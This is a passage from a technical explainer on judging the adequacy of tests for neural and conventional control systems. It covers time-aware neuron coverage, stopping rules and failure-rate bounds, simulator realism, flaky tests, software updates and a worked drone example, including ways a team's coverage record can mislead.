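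An activation score computed from separate inputs cannot distinguish ten isolated errors from ten in a row. For the same reason, an input with an error of 1 cannot distinguish the two oven networks. A tester has to run the control loop and look at the sequence of commands.

### Following activations over time

*FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed eight coverage criteria that use a neuron's output over a whole run. A criterion's score is the share of neurons that meet its condition at least once.

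| Criterion | Condition for a neuron |
|---|---|
| Instant | Its output exceeds h at some moment |
| Instant top-k | Its output is among the k largest in its layer at some moment |
| Timed | Its output stays above h for a period Δ |
| Timed top-k | Its output stays among the k largest for a period Δ |
| Positive differential | Its output rises by more than h within a period Δ |
| Negative differential | Its output falls by more than h within a period Δ |
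| Monotonic increase | Its output rises throughout a period Δ |
| Monotonic decrease | Its output falls throughout a period Δ |

For example, the timed criterion covers neuron n in a run of length τ if

there is a t in [0, τ − Δ] such that φ_n(t′) > h for every t′ in [t, t + Δ]

In the good oven network, b is positive while the heater is saturated at full power. When the reference steps from 0 to 1, the saturation lasts 0.6 seconds. With h = 0, this step covers b under the instant criterion but not under the timed criterion with a period of one second. A step to 3, which the oven cannot reach, covers b under both. If the engineer chooses a long enough period, the timed criterion therefore distinguishes brief saturation from sustained saturation, which branch coverage did not do in the windup example.

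A high score can also come from bad behaviour. After the step to 1, the good network's command only falls, while the overcorrecting network's command repeatedly jumps up by about 2. A positive differential criterion with a threshold of 1 would therefore count the output unit as covered only in the worse controller. As with state coverage, engineers can use these scores to compare test suites but not controllers.

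The FalsifAI tool combines the criteria with falsification. *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) describes its outer loop as looking for input signals that raise coverage and its inner loop as searching near them for a violation. The evaluation covered 18 networks in three control systems, with six requirements and more than 12,000 runs. FalsifAI found violations significantly more often than S-TaLiRo and Breach, another established tool. Neither of those tools uses the network's activations.

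Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of FalsifAI guided by coverage of the input signals instead of the neurons. They concluded that the activation criteria were the better guide overall, but the original did not beat this version in every case. Much of FalsifAI's advantage over the established tools may therefore come from exploring more widely, which an engineer can do without access to the network.

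Lyu and colleagues instead used adapted versions of the criteria to find the faulty neurons after a failure. They changed one to three weights at a time in networks for a cruise control, a fuel control, a water tank and a steam condenser, which gave 3,504 faulty systems. For each neuron, their method counts how often it was active in passing tests and in failing tests before the violation began. Neurons active mainly in failing tests are the most suspicious.

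The method's score is based on the share of altered neurons it finds as the list of suspects grows from one neuron to a fifth of the network. Random selection scores about 0.10. The positive differential criterion averages 0.21 over the 12 combinations of network and requirement, and the instant criterion averages 0.20. Activations contain information about these faults, but following their rise over time adds little to checking whether a neuron was ever active. On one steam condenser network, neither criterion does better than random selection.

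A repair tool then adjusted the weights of the suspected neurons. In six networks with faults caused by poor training, it raised the pass rate from 53–89% to 100%, apparently on the same tests that had guided the repair. The study did not test whether suites with higher time-aware coverage reveal more faults.

### Covering a symbolic model of the world

Other measures don't depend on the neurons. State coverage, for example, works for any controller, as Sheikhi and Bak showed by applying Coverage Explorer to a collision-avoidance system. But for a car with cameras, a grid over positions and speeds leaves out much of what matters, such as whether a parked bus hides a pedestrian.

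Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October, propose to measure coverage on a symbolic world model. This is a description of the surroundings that a program can read, with objects, their properties and the relations between them. They define adequacy at three levels:

- **Entities and relations.** The tests should include the relevant objects, properties, relations, changes of state and patterns of interaction.
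- **Hazards.** The tests should include known ways of failing, broken rules and dangerous combinations of conditions.
- **Safety boundaries.** The tests should approach the limits within which each component is supposed to work, such as the poorest visibility for which the camera software is specified, and include transitions from normal to degraded operation.

For the car, the first level might require a test suite to include a pedestrian, a bus and the relation "hidden behind". The second might require a pedestrian stepping out from behind the bus, and the third might require the same event in fog at the visibility limit. Engineers could understand a gap in such a list far more easily than a list of inactive neurons.

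The proposal gives no formula, so a team would have to decide what to count. Six kinds of object that can each be ahead of the car, beside it, crossing its path or hidden from it give 24 items. If the team lists children separately from adults, there are 28. The score therefore depends on how the list is worded, as it does with requirement coverage.

The symbolic model may also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that if the perception software misses a pedestrian, later reasoning can be logically correct but based on a false description of the scene. The same error would corrupt the coverage score, because the tool would record an empty road in a test where a pedestrian was present. In simulation, engineers can avoid this by taking the list of objects from the simulator instead of from the controller's perception.

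Zheng and colleagues report no experiment with the three-level criterion and list symbolic world-model coverage among the tasks for future research. Some related tools already exist. TARGET turns written traffic rules into driving scenarios, and SAFE does the same with accident reports. Researchers have also proved safety properties of some neural controllers, including one for emergency braking, together with a model of the plant. But nobody has yet shown that a test suite that covers more entities, hazards and boundaries finds more faults.

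## Deciding when testing may stop

No coverage criterion for neural or hand-written controllers defines a score at which testing is complete. Teams still have to stop, because a test generator can run indefinitely and every closed-loop run takes time. They can choose from four stopping rules, which support very different conclusions.

| Rule | Testing stops when | What this supports | Main weakness |
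|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | The score reaches a set value, such as 90% | The tests exercised that share of the listed items | Nobody knows which value is enough |
| No new coverage | A long stretch of tests adds little | This generator has little left to reach | Another generator may reach more |
| Failed search | A falsification tool uses up its budget | This tool does not easily find a violation | The search may be stuck |
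| Statistical bound | Enough random runs pass | The failure rate is below a stated limit | The runs must represent real use |

A threshold for stopping is easy to audit but hard to justify. Some correct systems can never reach it, such as the one that scored only 40% on the automaton for its requirement.

A team can instead watch how fast coverage grows. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. *STADS* (2018) estimates the probability that the next random test will reach something new. One of its estimators, Good-Turing, divides the number of items that exactly one test has reached by the number of tests. Suppose that after 2,000 random drone flights, six cells of a grid have each been entered by exactly one flight. The next flight then has at most about a 0.3%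 chance of entering a cell that no flight has entered before.

The Good-Turing estimate of the remaining risk can be too cautious. Lee and Böhme report in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that waiting for it to fall below a threshold would take a tester seven times as long as with their own estimator. Both estimates depend on what the tester counts. For example, the one-minute windup test reaches no new branch, but it enters many new cells of a grid that includes the integrator's stored value.

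A failed search may be a reason to restart instead of stopping. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 iterations without improvement as a sign of a local minimum. Its experiments used requirements with known violations, which searches missed 10% to 45% of the time. If each search has a 45% chance of missing a violation, the chance that five independent searches all miss it is less than 2%. But the miss rate is unknown for a violation that has not been found.

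### The bound for runs without a failure

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n runs pass is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000 or more, this is at most 0.999^n. For 95% confidence, the team needs enough runs that a controller this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

If 2,995 runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails. For any other small failure rate p, the number of failure-free runs needed for the same confidence is roughly 3/p.

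Corso and colleagues give a looser bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, 2e^(−2np²) ≤ 0.05. It requires about 1.84 million runs for the same claim, more than 600 times as many, because it does not use the fact that failures are rare. They also describe a Bayesian approach, which starts with a belief about p and updates it after each run. If the team starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, 2,994 passes make it 95% probable that p is below 1 in 1,000.

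A team that wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,740 runs and has to decide this in advance. It also cannot keep running new batches of 2,995 until one has no failures, because a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a better than even chance of producing at least one such batch in 14 attempts.

The limit also applies per run, so the failure rate per hour depends on how long a run lasts. If each run lasts ten seconds, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 runs still means an average of one failure every 2.8 hours of operation.

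Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. For a rate of one in a billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would still need almost three and a half years, and any change to the software would restart the count. The result would also apply only to the simulator. A few thousand real flights cannot show that the simulator includes every cause of such a rare failure, so a claim at this level needs other support, such as proofs and redundant hardware.

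### Drawing tests as situations occur in use

The failure rate in the tests equals the failure rate in use only if wind, payload and commands occur equally often in both. Coverage-guided generators are designed to favour rare states, which breaks this condition. Their tests are also not independent, because each one depends on what earlier tests covered. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias, meaning that the probability of discovering a particular error rises as the fuzzer runs. They developed estimators for fuzzing that account for it. A controller team can also keep two suites, a coverage-guided one to find faults and a random one to estimate the failure rate.

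If the team knows how its tests differ from real use, it can correct the estimate with importance sampling. Let u(x) be the probability density of situation x in use and q(x) its density in the tests. The estimated failure rate from N tests is

(1/N) Σ u(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the tests that fail

Suppose strong gusts occur on 1% of a drone's flights, but the team includes them in half of its 10,000 tests. To correct for this, the team gives each gusty test a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each calm one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 50 gusty tests fail and no calm ones do, the raw failure rate is 0.5%, but the estimate for real use is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.01%. Without the extra gusts, the team could have expected only one failure in 10,000 tests, which is too few for a good estimate.

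The correction depends on the weights. If gusts actually occur on 3% of flights, the true rate is three times the estimate. A single failure in a calm test would also nearly triple the estimate. Corso and colleagues warn that large weights indicate a badly chosen test distribution, and mention combining the weighted estimate with one from ordinary random tests. No weighting can account for situations the tests never include. If the drone fails in rain and every test is dry, the estimate will miss those failures.

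### When the simulator differs from the plant

The Crazyflie study by Mandrioli and colleagues shows that a simulated failure rate can be far from the real one. Before seeding any faults, they flew the drone 30 times with its normal software, and it crashed immediately four times. The manufacturer suggests as a cause that moving parts in the motion sensor can get stuck. The simulations were deterministic and did not model this problem, so the same flight succeeded every time. The drone crashed on 13% of its real flights, but a team could have run 2,995 varied flights in such a simulator without a failure and claimed a failure rate below 0.1%.

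The study scored each flight by its integrated squared error, the sum over time of the squared distance between the desired and actual positions. For real flights, the researchers had to use the drone's own estimate of its position, and they allowed the score to rise by up to 20 because successful flights varied by as much as 10 centimetres.

| Software | Software in the loop | Hardware in the loop | Real flight |
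|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 134 | 135 | 202 |
| State estimator overwrites values it still needs | 134 | 134 | 214 |
| Clock at 800 Hz, not 1,000 Hz | 133 | 135 | 245 |
| Starting position wrong by 1.5 m | 1,856 | 1,869 | 1,400 |

In real flight, the estimator fault stays within the tolerance, so natural variation could hide a small effect.

Faults in the control equations had similar effects in every setup, while faults in timing and low-level code did not. Simulation is therefore better evidence about the control law than about sensor drivers or task scheduling. Mandrioli and colleagues recommend making the setups differ as much as possible in what they leave out, instead of making each as realistic as possible. This also helps locate faults, because a fault that appears in one setup but not in another probably lies in something that only the first includes.

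*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies a similar idea to driver-assistance software, on the expectation that verdicts are more reliable when two simulators agree. But simulators that share a wrong assumption can agree on a wrong verdict.

### Verdicts that change between runs

A flaky test can pass in one run and fail in the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, because of simulator bugs and the software that draws the images (*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, 2025). Amini, Naseri and Nejati also found that rerunning tests can change the number of failures detected (*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on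 Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2023).

How a team should handle variation between runs depends on its cause. If the controller makes random choices, the same variation will occur in use, so the team needs to measure the share of runs that fail. If the variation comes from the simulator's scheduling, the team should try to remove it. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied both kinds in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Their elevator dispatcher used a randomised search and ran in a deterministic simulator. For their wheeled robot, the variation came from the simulator, the image processing and the delays between programs. They also tested a robot arm whose neural network turned random noise into movements.

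A single pass is weak evidence when a test's result varies between runs. A test that fails 20% of the time still passes four runs out of five. Even 30 passes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the test fails less than 10% of the time. Teams often rerun a failed test and keep the pass, which weakens the evidence further. If a test fails half the time and the team accepts one pass in three attempts, it will accept the test 87.5% of the time.

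Valle and colleagues wanted to shorten long failing tests to the part that causes the failure. To decide whether a shortened test still fails in the same way, their basic method runs it 30 times and compares the frequency and characteristics of its failures with those of the original. A faster version runs each shortened test once and repeats it only when necessary. With 50 runs per decision, shortening a single test could take more than 24 hours.

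The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate for the wheeled robot was 100% on two of three circuits and above 80% on the third. Reliable failures make it much easier to check a repair. If a test used to fail 20% of the time, the team needs 14 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the repair made a difference, but only two if it used to fail 90% of the time.

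### Updates that make old results stale

In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested how well old test results still apply after a carmaker updates its software wirelessly. They simulated seven vehicles in 22 driving scenarios, with one controller for the distance to the car ahead and another for staying in the lane. The original software passed all 224 tests, which took 59 hours to run. They then applied five updates, one at a time, and reran the tests for the affected controller. They also tried a shortcut. If the vehicles had similar safety margins in a scenario before the update, they tested only the one with the smallest margin and assumed the same verdict for the rest. The last column gives the shortcut's results at the setting that saved the most time.

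| Update | Tests that failed | Failing tests identified by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Braking limited to 10% of full force | 46 of 133 | 85% |
| Following distance cut from 20 to 10 metres, with weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 96% |
| Steering limited to 10% | 33 of 91 | 82% |
| Controller predicts 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 32% |
| Road curvature signal multiplied by 0.1 | 7 of 91 | 100% |

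These changes are drastic, so the number of failures is not typical of updates. The second update also contradicts the requirement to stay 20 metres behind the next car, so some of its failures may only mean that the requirement is out of date. The results still show a risk in the shortcut. It saved 26% to 30% of the testing time, but for the shorter prediction it missed two-thirds of the failing tests, because the old margins no longer showed which vehicles would behave alike.

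Bombarda and colleagues also used the old margins to order the tests, running those with the smallest robustness values first. Failing tests came at position 26 on average, compared with 57 in random order. For each of the three lane-keeping updates, the first test failed. For the shorter following distance, however, the first failure came at the ninth test, compared with about the third on average in random order.

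Running the tests in a good order helps a team reject a bad update quickly, but approving a good one still requires running them all. Drivers may also install some updates and skip others, which adds more versions to test. With at most one update per controller, the five updates allow 11 new combinations, and a full 59-hour rerun for each would take 27 days.

The count of clean runs used in the statistical bound returns to zero after an update unless the team can show that the change cannot affect the tested behaviour. Even a small change may matter, as when a slightly longer sampling period made the oven controller unstable.

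### An adequacy record for a drone

An adequacy record lists, for each criterion, what the tests covered, what they missed and what the team decided. The example below uses illustrative figures for the altitude controller of a small inspection drone. The team set the targets before testing and recorded the versions of the software and the simulator. All rows except the last come from software-in-the-loop tests.

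| Criterion | Space | Score (target) | Gaps | Assumption | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 210 branch outcomes | 98% (100%) | Four outcomes for a failed height sensor | The drone flies with the same code | Write the missing requirement, then test it |
| Seeded faults | 120 faults that can break a requirement | 90% (85%) | 12 missed, 9 of them in the height estimator | They resemble the team's past mistakes | Accept, but add gust tests |
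| Input pairs | Payload, battery, wind and starting height: 63 pairs | 100% (100%) | Combinations of three; wind above 8 m/s | Operators obey the wind limit | Accept, and state the limit in the manual |
| State cells | Height, vertical speed and integrator value: 1,000 cells | 41% (60%) | Mostly fast climbs and descents | The grid is fine enough | Search for the missing states or prove them unreachable |
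| Requirements | 8 formulas, each with at least 50 non-vacuous runs | 7 of 8 (8 of 8) | Only 3 runs triggered a low-battery landing | The formulas express what users need | Add 47 runs that trigger it |
| Frequency and amplitude | 0.1 to 2 Hz, up to 6 m: 100 cells | 92% (90%) | References held for more than 5 seconds | Other references stay constant | Accept, but add ten-minute holds |
| Simulated failure rate | 2,995 one-minute flights drawn from customers' logs | 0 failures (0) | Weather missing from the logs | Logs and simulator match future use | Accept "below 1 in 1,000" for the simulator |
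| Real failure rate | 59 flights | 0 failures (0) | No strong gusts | Test flights resemble customers' flights | Accept "below 1 in 20" |

The team cannot stop yet, because it missed the targets for branches, states and requirements. An average over the rows would hide this, since full coverage of input pairs would make up for an untested sensor failure. If the sensor tests lead to a code change, the results in both failure-rate rows will no longer apply to the current code, so it makes sense to run the random flights last. The two failure rates also show how much the team relies on its simulator, since the real flights alone support only an upper limit of 1 in 20.

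### How such a record can mislead

Suppose the team sees state coverage of 41% and lowers the target from 60% to 40%. The row now shows a pass, although the team has added no tests. Any suite can pass if someone sets the threshold after seeing the score. The record should therefore give the date of each target and, when someone changes a target, keep the old value and the reason for the change.

The team could also raise the score by narrowing the range. The grid divides vertical speed into ten intervals between −3 and 3 metres per second. If the team keeps only the four between −1.2 and 1.2, 400 cells remain. If the tests occupy 352 of them, the score rises from 41% to 88%, again without a new test, and the list of gaps no longer includes the fast climbs and descents.

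A narrower range is legitimate if the team can prove that the drone never leaves it. A limit on commanded speed does not prove this, because a gust can push the drone past that limit. If the team changes the range, the record should show both scores and the reason for the change.

Narrowing can also distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose the team draws its 2,995 tests from the customers' logs after removing every flight with a fast climb or descent. The limit of 1 in 1,000 then applies only to the remaining flights. If 2% of real flights include a fast climb or descent and the drone fails on all of them, its actual failure rate is at least 2%, twenty times the limit in the record.
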